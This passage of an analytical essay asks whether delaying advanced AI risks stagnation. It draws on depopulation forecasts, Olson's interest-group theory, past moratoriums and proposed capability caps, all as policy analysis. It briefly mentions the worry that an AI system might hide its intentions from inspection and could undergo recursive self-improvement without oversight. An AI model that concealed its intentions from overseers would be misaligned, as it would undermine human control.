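In the chapter *With a Whimper*, later developed into their book *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears ask how many people would live if low fertility lasted. They use a standard demographic method that follows each year's newborns as they age, have children and die. They take the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assume that every country converges on the same fertility rate over a few decades.

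If that rate is 1.66, the US figure for 2020, fewer than 30 billion people will be born from now on. About 120 billion have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Annual births, about 140 million in 2022, would fall below 10 million by 2445. They would fall that low by 2345 at a rate of 1.5, and by 2660 at 1.8. Geruso and Spears do not expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. They chose 10 million annual births as a round number at which a complex economy might run into trouble, but no evidence shows that trouble would start at that number.

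Their main evidence that fertility will stay low is historical. They count 27 countries with reliable records in which women's average number of children over their lifetimes fell below 1.9 after the 1950 birth cohort. In none of them has the average since risen above 2. They know of no force that would make fertility settle at replacement, since each couple chooses only the size of its own family. They also cite a statistical projection by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of world fertility remaining below replacement until 2300.

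Twenty-seven countries without a recovery in birth rates are weaker evidence than 27 independent trials would be, because the countries went through the same decades with similar technology and increasingly similar ways of life. The record also covers only a few generations, so it is good evidence against a quick rebound but little evidence about birth rates in the 23rd century.

Geruso and Spears defend demographic projections by noting that the UN's 1990 forecast for 2025 was off by only 3.6%. That accuracy comes in large part from population momentum, because many of the people who will be alive in 35 years have already been born. A forecast for 2300 depends instead on the choices of people whose great-grandparents are not yet alive, so Schliesser's objection to long-range growth models applies to it too. The projection is best read as a conditional claim that the population will be tiny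 if fertility stays near present levels for three centuries.

The cause of low fertility is also unknown, which makes it hard to predict what would end it. Economic theories focus on the rising cost of educating children, and cultural theories focus on a turn towards personal fulfilment or the unequal burden on mothers. Geruso and Spears find that no single theory fits all the facts. South India has fertility below replacement even though only a minority of women there do paid work. Sweden spends about twice as large a share of its income on family benefits as the United States, yet both countries had a fertility rate of 1.70 in 2019.

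Geruso and Spears give three reasons why a small population might progress less. One is that people in a large economy can specialize. A world with far fewer people would have far fewer molecular biologists, and Geruso and Spears doubt that it could have produced mRNA vaccines in time for the COVID-19 pandemic. Another is that anyone can use an idea without using it up, so each additional discoverer can benefit everyone. This is the mechanism in Jones's model.

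The third reason is that a larger population can more easily pay for protection against catastrophes. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether it threatens 10 billion people or 10 million. If incomes per person were equal, a 0.1% tax in the larger world would raise twice as much as a 50% tax in the smaller one. This argument applies to asteroid defence and perhaps to vaccine development, where most of the cost comes before the first dose. It is weaker for dangers that people create, which Geruso and Spears set aside, because a smaller population may also contain fewer people capable of building a weapon.

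### Hanson's long pause

Robin Hanson expects progress to stop much sooner than Geruso and Spears's dates might suggest. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. If the economy shrinks with the population, innovation will "grind to a halt" and resume only long after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

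He estimates how much innovation will happen first by comparing two economies of equal size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. The shrinking economy produces a finite total over all future time, and the growing one produces the same total in T years:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, and a fertility rate of about 1.48 halves the population every 60 years. With those figures, the period of decline would produce about as much innovation as 43 years at the recent pace. Hanson adds 30 years of ordinary growth before the decline begins, for a total of about 73 years' worth. The total is 58 if the population halves every 30 years, and 92 if it halves every 120 years.

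Hanson's result agrees closely with Jones's. If technology normally advances by 1% a year, Hanson's 43 years' worth of progress raises it by about 54%, and Jones's formula gives about 53% for the same rate of population decline and a β of 3. Both calculations make progress depend on the total amount of research or production ever carried out, so neither independently confirms the other.

In a later forecast, *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, written around 2024, Hanson describes an economic decline and a pause in innovation that would start in about 40 years and last several centuries. He thinks that cheap human-level AI would prevent this, and that policies to slow AI would make it harder for such AI to arrive in time. He considered meeting that deadline "quite a challenge", which looks pessimistic given recent advances in AI research and mathematics. However, a deliberate halt would again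 make the deadline hard to meet.

### Would high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

If people with many children tend to have children who also want large families, low fertility should eventually correct itself. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this effect into the UN's forecasting model. For countries that have already completed the shift to small families, they replaced the UN's steady long-run average with an equation that biologists use for inherited traits:

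change in fertility per generation = heritability × (average family size among children − average number of children per woman)

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families put it at 0.2 to 0.4 for fertility in modern populations, and Collins and Page used 0.3. The term in brackets is positive because large families contain more of the children. This term always equals one child under the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page assumed. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, enough to lift a country from 1.8 to replacement level in about 30 years.

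This change raised the model's projected world fertility rate for the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and its projected population for 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. So far, the world rate has fallen instead of rising, and it was already down to about 2.2 in 2026. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could delay the rise they predict.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the equation implies rising fertility in every country that has completed the shift, whereas fertility in developed countries has fallen over the past half century. They also show that population growth is not guaranteed even if family size is inherited. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, a fraction p of those daughters keep the group's way of life, and nobody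 joins from outside. The group grows only if p × F is greater than 1.

A population can shrink even when its high-fertility group attracts converts. In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom stay in the group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. Daughters strongly tend to resemble their mothers, yet the whole population shrinks by a little over 1% per generation once the proportions of the two groups stabilize.

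For the most fertile groups, though, the condition is easy to meet. Jones mentions fertility above seven children per woman among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel in recent decades. That is about 3.4 daughters per woman, so such a group grows as long as it keeps about 30% of them. But its fertility may not stay that high. Arenberg and colleagues found fertility falling in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious.

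These are broad populations, so their record is weaker evidence about small communities that deliberately keep apart from the surrounding culture. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa modelled groups with high fertility and high retention. They found that such groups make up a growing share of the population until the total begins to grow, and they consider extinction unlikely even if every country stays below replacement. Geruso and Spears doubt that the social pressure that holds a small community together would work on hundreds of millions of people. Hanson expects the Amish and Orthodox Jews to end the decline, but in *How Long Will Population Fall?* he is troubled that no such effect appeared during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome.

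Even a successful group would need a long time to reverse the decline in world population. Suppose that 8 million of the world's 8 billion people belong to communities that grow by 2% a year, while the rest of humanity shrinks by 1% a year. World population would fall for about 200 years, to roughly 1.5 billion, and return to 8 billion about 340 years from the start. Geruso and Spears cite a simulation by Warren (2015) in which inherited fertility took around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

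Because some groups have high fertility, humanity probably wouldn't die out, but technological progress could still be interrupted. The groups in Hanson's forecast flourish partly because they resist outside innovation. If their descendants also resisted it, the population could recover long before research did.

### More researchers per head

Jones's model holds constant the share of people who produce ideas, but a determined society could raise that share and keep its number of researchers steady for several centuries as its population shrinks. If the population falls by 1% a year, the share has to rise by 1% a year, doubling about every 70 years. If one person in 1,000 does research today, the share would reach one in 100 after about 230 years and one in ten after about 460.

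Keeping technology growing at a constant rate is much harder. With β at 3, technology growth of 1% a year requires research effort to grow by 3% a year, so in a population shrinking by 1% a year, the share of people in research would have to rise by about 4% a year. Starting from 0.1% of the population, that share would reach 1% after 58 years, 10% after 115 years, and 100% after about 170 years. Long before then, new recruits would probably be less suited to research than the first ones, and an ageing population would need many of the same people to care for the old.

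### Slower progress and the people who live through it

Even if a smaller population makes discoveries more slowly, the people in it might not be worse off on average than they would have been in a larger one. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, points out that halving the population delays a cure for cancer but also halves the number of people who live through each year without it. If the rate of discovery is proportional to population (λ = 1), the same number of years of human life pass before the cure arrives, whatever the size of the population.

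A smaller population gets more from each researcher if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. But if knowledge decays over time, a larger population has an advantage, because more people live before the knowledge is lost. With the duplication parameter λ at 0.75, Kuruc finds that the smaller population does better if knowledge decays by 0.1% a year, and the larger does better if it decays by 0.3%. Almost nobody has studied how fast knowledge decays, so we don't know which effect is larger.

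Population size matters more if a catastrophe will come at a fixed time than if a discovery will cause it. If an asteroid will destroy humanity in a certain year, a smaller population means that fewer people will have lived by then and that they will have learned less. When the danger is that any discovery might be fatal, a smaller population reaches the fatal one later, after the same number of people have lived.

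If a society defers the inventions it considers most dangerous, a larger share of its remaining risk comes from hazards that arise as time passes. Slow research is a disadvantage against those hazards.

### A delay of decades and a delay of centuries

The table below follows Jones's example year by year, with β at 3, λ at 1, and both initial growth and population decline at 1% a year. It assumes that the decline starts today.

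| Years from now | Population, relative to today | Annual growth of technology | Technology, as a multiple of today's level | The same, with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 0.53% | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.28% | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.13% | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.01% | 1.57 | 2.15 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.002% | 1.58 | 2.52 |

After 20 years, the shrinking society's technology is about 1% behind that of a society with a constant population, and after 50 years about 4%. Most of the slowdown during those decades comes from ideas getting harder to find, which the number of births does not affect. After 300 years the gap is 27%, and progress in the shrinking society has nearly stopped.

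Even these small early losses are probably overestimates for the world as a whole, because its population has not started to fall. A 30-year halt to AI beginning now would end at about the time world population peaks on Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate, and decades before the peak on the UN's projection. Children born during the halt would also be too young to contribute much research until near its end. The losses could come sooner in countries that do a lot of research and have shrinking populations, such as China, Japan and Germany. India and African countries could make up for them if they trained and employed many more researchers.

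Low fertility also began long before anyone proposed halting AI. A 30-year halt would add to the danger from depopulation only if AI would have made up for the missing researchers during that time, or if the halt lasted much longer than planned.

The proposed halts have no fixed end, so they could last too long. In Jones's example, a society does half of all the research it will ever do in the first 70 years. If making AI safe took more than a century of work at today's level of effort, that society would never finish unless it moved people into the work from other fields. Some technologies that might raise birth rates or lengthen lives would face the same limit.

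Depopulation would rule out a long reflection on the scale MacAskill describes. His 10,000-year debate among 10 billion people would require 100 trillion years of human life, while the 30 billion future births in Geruso and Spears's projection would supply about 2.4 trillion if everyone lived to 80. To deliberate for millennia, a civilization would first have to bring its fertility back to replacement level and keep it there, which no country whose fertility has fallen well below that level has yet done.

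## Would the institutions that enforce a delay decay, and would the delay ever end?

A civilization that deferred a technology would need institutions to enforce the delay and, eventually, to end it. Those institutions could weaken until somebody built the technology anyway. They could also become so rigid that the delay continued long after it had served its purpose. The economist Mancur Olson's theory of how societies lose the ability to change is relevant to both dangers.

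### How stable societies become rigid

Institutional sclerosis is the slow loss of a society's ability to change, as organized groups accumulate and protect their positions. Olson set out the theory in his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*. *Explaining the rain*, Heckelman's survey of the following 25 years of research, traces the theory back to Olson's earlier work on why people join groups.

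Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $1,000 from a tariff that would take $100,000 of lobbying to win. Together they would gain $1 million. But each firm benefits whether or not it contributes, so each would rather let the others pay, and the campaign may never start. If only four firms shared the same $1 million, each would gain $250,000 and would come out ahead even if it paid for all the lobbying. Members of a small group can also see who isn't contributing. Large groups usually need another way to get people to join, such as cheap insurance for members, or ostracism and violence against those who don't join.

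Olson argued that such groups have more reason to lobby for subsidies than for economic growth. A group whose members earn 1% of national income receives about 1% of the benefit of faster growth but pays the whole cost of campaigning for it. If it wins a subsidy, it keeps all the money and bears about 1% of any damage to the economy. It can therefore gain from a measure that costs society up to 100 times what the group receives. A federation that includes half the workforce would bear much more of the damage, so it has a reason to restrain itself.

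Even small interest groups take time to organize, so a stable country accumulates more of them over the decades. They draw talent and money away from innovation and into contests over who gets what. They also slow the adoption of new technologies and the movement of workers and capital to new uses, because their members often stand to lose from both.

Upheaval can clear these groups away. According to Prospect's *Good government*, Olson argued that political stability was bad for growth and pointed to the economic miracles in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Constant upheaval does not help, because it gives new groups openings to exploit. Heckelman writes that the theory predicts the best growth where an upheaval is recent but people expect stability to follow.

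### What later tests found

Olson tested the theory on US states. He measured each state's age from the year it joined the Union, or from the end of the Civil War for the defeated Confederate states. Older states had more union members, and incomes grew more slowly in older states and in states with more union members. However, the older states also had older industries, which alone could explain their slower growth.

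In *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, Oates and Wallis repeated Olson's comparison using data from the whole twentieth century instead of the 1960s. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, though one might expect the opposite if lobbies enlarge government as they accumulate.

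Comparisons between countries have a different weakness, because a country ruined by war can grow quickly just by rebuilding, whether or not the war weakened its lobbies. Comparing income levels instead of growth rates avoids much of this problem, and a 1992 test of that kind rejected the strong form of the theory, in which wars and revolutions make countries better off.

Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, also dispute the mechanism. They argue that having more associations does not give them more political influence, and they present evidence that associations can help an economy. For instance, trade associations can train workers whom no single firm would pay to train.

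Reviewers of this literature disagree about how well the evidence supports Olson's theory. Heckelman judges that regressions and national case studies support it about equally well, though not universally. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy, in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?* (2009), finds the hypothesis sensible but supporting evidence hard to find. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, pooled the published results statistically, found that they diverge, and suggested that the theory is too complex for standard econometric tests. If so, the theory might still be true, but a forecast should not rely on it much. Olson's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to halt technological progress in one country, let alone worldwide.

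Stable societies would accumulate interest groups with or without a ban on AI, so the resulting sclerosis counts against delay only if the ban makes it worse or AI would have cured it.

### Interest groups under a ban

Olson's reasoning also applies to enforcing a ban. Everyone benefits when a government prevents a catastrophe, so no one group has much reason to pay for a campaign to keep the ban strict. The profit from an exemption would go to one company or ministry, which would have more reason to lobby for it. Over the years, this lobbying would tend to weaken the rules through exceptions for medicine, defence or favoured firms, even if most people still supported the ban.

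Other groups would gain from keeping the ban. Inspectors would owe their jobs to it, as would many people in professions that AI could otherwise replace. AI companies would be the best-organized opponents at first, but after a few decades they would have closed or moved into other business. Support for a long ban could therefore keep growing as organized opposition disappeared.

A worldwide ban would also lack a check that national bans face. When interest groups hold back a technology in one country, that country's firms lose customers to foreign rivals and its voters can see what they are missing. If no country has the technology, nobody can make that comparison.

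### Hanson's case against the long reflection

Hanson thinks the long reflection would need far more control than its advocates expect. He begins his 2021 post by observing that large social changes usually come from many small local choices that point in the same direction. Within a few decades, such choices can add up to a change, such as the fall in birth rates, that people could reverse only with enormous effort.

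Governments would have to control ordinary decisions about work, family, migration and trade everywhere to prevent all practically irreversible change for centuries, whereas they need to stop only a few exceptional events to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson concludes that only a world government could prevent such change.

Hanson also doubts that such a government would ever let the reflection end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate would come to think of it as proper, and perhaps ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the regime might continue forever. Felix Stocker, whom he quotes, asks why a civilization that had managed to run a philosophy project for 10,000 years would want to stop.

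The veto is a serious obstacle even when most people want to end the delay. If ten blocs of countries must all agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten do is only 11%.

Ord had already rejected a world government in the sense of a single point of control. He warned that it could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He guessed that humanity could become safe with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This answers only part of Hanson's objection, because Ord's rules are meant to prevent catastrophes, while Hanson asks what it would take to prevent irreversible change.

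How much control the reflection would need therefore depends on what counts as irreversible. If the term covers only a few dramatic acts, such as sending ships to other star systems, a government could watch for launches without controlling how people live. Defenders of the long reflection read the term this way, and they would allow changes that are very hard to reverse but reversible in principle. Hanson has replied that the distinction depends on how much people would sacrifice to undo a change, and that if they would sacrifice anything, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. That is correct, but a society could still choose a threshold and restrict only the changes beyond it. Hanson accepts that slowing change might be possible in a few areas for a limited time.

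Part of the disagreement concerns values. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of emulated human brains that copy themselves, work very long hours and mostly live near subsistence. He has written that he values a great deal in this world and would prefer even an unregulated version of it to an everlasting reflection. Many of his opponents would prefer the reflection, because they fear that unregulated competition will end in extinction or in a world with little that people now care about. Hanson's values underlie his view that a permanent regime would be worse than the alternatives, but not his prediction that the regime might never end.

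### Moral inquiry without growth or competition

A critic of the long reflection argued in 2022 that it could turn into a great stagnation in which people became worse at moral reasoning. The critic assumed that the reflection would hold down economic growth, but acknowledged that this was one interpretation of the proposal, chosen to see what could go wrong.

The critic starts from the fact that mistakes in practical life have consequences. Hunters with false beliefs about animals go hungry, firms that misjudge their customers lose money, and armies that misunderstand the world lose wars. These pressures reward careful thought in general, and people can then apply the same habits to ethics. A civilization without war, growth or expansion would lose much of the pressure to think carefully.

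Ideas would still compete for followers, but according to the critic, the winners would increasingly be those that are enjoyable to believe, make believers look good, or make people ashamed to disagree, and truth would matter less. The critic thinks this has already happened more in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in businesses, which have to make a profit.

Stagnation would also give people a stronger motive to distort moral arguments. In a growing economy, most people can become better off without taking anything from others. Once growth stops, one group's gain is another's loss, so people would argue harder that they deserve a larger share. They would use the language of moral philosophy to defend a conclusion they had already reached.

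Neither Ord nor MacAskill calls for an end to growth during the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks for cultural and intellectual diversity and fairly free migration. If people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better to live in. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in political office.

The critic replies that migration is an unreliable test. A society could attract migrants because it lives off its neighbours, or because it raises few children and relies on people raised elsewhere. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might have to keep any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. These rules could force the most attractive countries to turn migrants away, and migration would then no longer show where people want to live.

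The argument overstates how well competition selects for truth. Tobacco companies competed fiercely, yet they spent decades denying that smoking causes cancer because the denial was profitable. War rewards accurate beliefs about metallurgy and logistics, but an army can win whatever it believes about slavery. The point about shares of a fixed economy is stronger because it rests only on the ordinary assumption that people argue in their own interest. It applies to any long delay that ends growth, including a halt to AI.

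### Why a ban on AI would become harder to enforce

A halt to AI would not require freezing society, so much of Hanson's objection does not apply to it. But building AI becomes cheaper over time. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate that Alexander summarized, argued that an indefinite pause would therefore need increasingly strict enforcement.

Barnett noted that the price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on chip production made computing 11 times as expensive, three and a half halvings, or roughly seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. Algorithms have improved faster still. One estimate, with wide uncertainty, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months.

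The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $100 million when the ban begins. It assumes that computing prices halve every two and a half years.

| Years after the ban begins | Cost if only hardware improves | Cost if algorithms improve as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about $6 million | about $600 |
| 20 | about $400,000 | less than one cent |
| 30 | about $24,000 | less than one cent |

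The figures in the last column are too small to take literally, since no such trend can continue for so long. But they show why Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Improvements in algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so Barnett thinks stopping them would require worldwide monitoring and policing of what people now regard as free speech.

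Governments would also have a strong motive to cheat. They have repeatedly tried and failed to eliminate tax havens, because any country that offers low taxes attracts capital from the others. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades might be possible only under a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. He worried that the damage would persist after the pause ended, and noted that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans decades after reunification.

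Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the debate, replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If they did, AI development would resume within decades, which would limit the risk of stagnation. But this would also defeat the purpose of the pause, and the first to resume might be the governments and companies that cared least about safety.

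The argument is weaker if a treaty slows research. Both cost trends come from a period of heavy and growing investment in computing. A world that banned frontier AI would spend less on the fastest chips and employ fewer people to improve algorithms, so costs would fall more slowly than in the table. If algorithms stopped improving, monitoring large purchases of chips could remain effective for perhaps 20 or 30 years. Over a century, even slow progress would make enforcement very difficult.

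### Moratoriums that ended and restrictions that lasted

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no predictable end. He thought this could happen if governments banned the technology outright, extended a ban they had intended to be temporary, or regulated so strictly that nobody could build it. Each of these has happened to some other technology.

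| Technology | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed their experiments |
| Gain-of-function research (work that can make viruses more dangerous) | 2014 | The US government resumed funding in 2017, then ordered a new suspension in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned such tests |
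| Human cloning | late 1990s | Many countries still ban it |
| German nuclear power | 2011 | A three-month shutdown of older reactors led to a complete phase-out by 2023 |
| New US nuclear reactors | no formal ban | Total capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990 |

The recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly partly because the scientists who called for it wanted to resume the work and had a practical way to reduce the danger. At a conference at Asilomar in California, they matched each type of experiment to a level of physical and biological containment. As researchers gained experience without accidents, US authorities relaxed the rules.

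Cloning had neither advantage. Many people object to the act itself and would still object if it were shown to be safe. Few people care enough about cloning themselves to campaign for it, and infertile couples have other treatments.

Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's temporary reactor shutdown in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The country had had a strong anti-nuclear movement for decades, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law, which Merkel's coalition had softened only months before the accident. The shutdown lasted because it gave an existing majority what it wanted. By the time the last three reactors were due to close in April 2023, polls found that most Germans opposed the closure, but it went ahead. The restriction thus continued without majority support, whereas Hanson predicts that people will come to love a long restriction.

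The American case is harder to attribute to regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Barnett blames regulators' ability to keep tightening requirements, but cheap natural gas, slow growth in electricity demand and the industry's own cost overruns also discouraged utilities from applying. Regulators had little reason to relax their requirements, since the public would blame them for an accident but not credit them for a reactor that ran safely.

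These cases suggest that moratoriums end soon when an organized group wants to resume and can point to an accepted way of making the work safe. But a participant in the debate chose these half a dozen cases, so they cannot establish a general rule. If the pattern holds, a moratorium on AI would resemble the short ones because powerful companies and governments back the technology. It would also resemble the lasting ones, because researchers have no accepted equivalent of a containment laboratory for a system that may be smarter than they are.

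None of the lasting restrictions noticeably slowed technology in general. Giving up nuclear power meant burning more coal and gas, which harmed health and the climate, but other power stations could supply the same electricity, so laboratories and factories kept working. This is only slightly reassuring about AI, because many fields of research have no equally good substitute for it.

Nuclear power also shows that governments can reverse a long restriction. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in 2025. That year President Trump ordered US regulators to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months and set a target of quadrupling capacity by 2050. Companies that need electricity for data centres now lobby for reactors, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could restart it. In 2024 world nuclear output also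 passed its 2006 peak, largely because China had kept building reactors.

Resuming is slow, however, after an industry has lost its skills. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. Their builders had to recreate supply chains and train workers because the United States had almost stopped building reactors. China and South Korea had kept those skills, but under a successful worldwide ban, no country would keep them.

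### How a short halt could become permanent

One danger of a pause, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Governments might keep extending the ban without ever declaring it permanent. The paper describes two ways this could happen even if everyone sincerely intended to resume development eventually.

Ordinary procrastination is one reason a delay might never end. People often treat something unpleasant as much worse if it happens now than if it happens later. A swimmer who has decided to go in may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, and Bostrom calculates that a steady discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. When the date for launching superintelligence arrived, leaders might decide that today was too soon, set a new date, and then postpone again.

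A delay could also be extended repeatedly without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, with several decades left to live. Each of them may reasonably prefer to wait 20 years for a safer launch. Twenty years later they have retired, and a new group of healthy, middle-aged people makes the same decision.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most circumstances, because some company or country will eventually go ahead. He is more concerned about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki want a similar international body that could slow frontier AI development if necessary.

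The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer stops voluntarily to do more safety work, the pause lasts only until a competitor catches up, which at present would take a few months. A national moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a mass movement that stigmatizes the technology rather than from a technical judgement. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, since tight enforcement leaves nowhere for development to continue. Loose enforcement avoids that outcome but moves the work to secret programmes and uncooperative states. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is therefore more likely to become permanent the better it is enforced.

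Barnett describes another obstacle to ending a pause. If chips and algorithms improve while training large models is banned, AI capabilities could jump almost overnight once the ban ends. A longer pause makes the jump larger, which gives governments more reason to fear ending the pause. Slowing research on chips and algorithms as well would reduce this problem, but it would restrict science more broadly.

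Barnett did not think a permanent pause was particularly likely. The mechanisms are plausible, but all the lasting restrictions in the table are less than a century old, and they concern technologies that offered much smaller rewards than AI does.

### End dates and tests

The simplest protection against a permanent ban is an end date. When a law expires unless legislators renew it, those who want to keep it have to win a new vote. This worked for the US ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and let lapse in 2004. It worked less well for the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. Several were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020.

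Small differences in the chance of renewal have a large effect on how long a ban is likely to last. Suppose a ban comes up for renewal every five years. If the chance of renewal is 80% each time, the ban lasts 25 years on average, and the chance that it survives 20 votes and so lasts more than a century is about 1%. If the chance is 95%, the average is 100 years, and the chance of lasting more than a century is 36%. These figures assume that the chance of renewal stays the same. It will rise if people grow used to the ban, as Hanson expects.

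If a ban on a dangerous technology has a fixed end date, it may expire before anyone has made the technology safe. A test avoids this by tying the end of the ban to evidence. Bostrom prefers such a policy to a fixed delay because developers could launch early if the results were good and wait if they were bad.

The tests may not be very informative. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance stays at 80%, the system passes three tests in a row less than 1% of the time. At 20% it passes all three 51% of the time, and at 10%, 73% of the time. Three passes would therefore rule out the most dangerous systems but would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

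Requiring proof of safety could amount to a permanent ban. The main fear is that an AI system might hide its intentions even from close inspection, and Barnett doubted that companies could prove the absence of hidden intentions within decades, or perhaps even centuries. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the same debate, did not see this as a total ban. He wanted strict rules to remain in force indefinitely, with regulators approving particular kinds of system as experts showed them to be safe. Under his plan, people would get some of the benefits of AI even if it were never proven safe in general.

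Commercial whaling shows that meeting a technical test may not be enough to end a delay. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set catch limits to zero and promised to reconsider by 1990. The commission later accepted in principle its scientists' method for setting sustainable catches, but never used it to allow hunting. By then many member countries opposed killing whales at all, and lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority. Many people are glad of the result, but the countries that agreed to a pause for scientific reasons ended up with an indefinite ban for moral ones, much as Hanson expects of the long reflection.

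An AI treaty could reduce this risk by specifying whose agreement is needed to lift or renew the ban. The ban is more likely to become permanent if lifting it requires near-unanimity, and more likely to end early if renewing it does. Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting it, such as a consensus on which alignment methods work, could let a few sceptical experts or governments prolong the ban for a long time.

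### Moving limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different design in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's piece, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

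Such a plan needs a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

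Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. But he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss is measured after a model's initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also manipulate the measure, and a cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

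Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared open models, whose trained weights are published, that had the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies' unpublished models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so ten years of advances would take about 19.

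A limit that leaves half of progress untouched is a weak safeguard if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but for the same reason it carries little risk of stagnation. Even if the companies never agreed to raise it, AI would keep improving for some time through better reinforcement learning, and researchers in other fields could use the improved systems. A stricter limit that also covered later training would give more protection, but if the companies then failed to agree on the next step, progress would halt at whatever level AI had reached.

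Unlike a treaty, Pachocki's plan has each company adopt the moving limits for itself, so a company that loses patience can leave, and its rivals will be under pressure to follow. This makes a permanent halt unlikely and early abandonment quite likely. An international body with the power to hold every company to the limits would reverse those odds. Bostrom fears that this kind of authority might never decide that the time is right to proceed.

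## What happened to past societies that stopped advancing?

Technological progress has slowed in several large and inventive societies. Their histories give some evidence about whether small populations, entrenched interest groups or government restrictions can stop progress.

### Growth that fades

For most of history, slow progress was normal. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) used world population as a rough measure of technology, because before the industrial age better techniques mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. By his figures, population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, a rate that doubles it roughly every 1,900 years. From then until 1600 it grew by about 0.07% a year, which doubles it roughly every 950 years.

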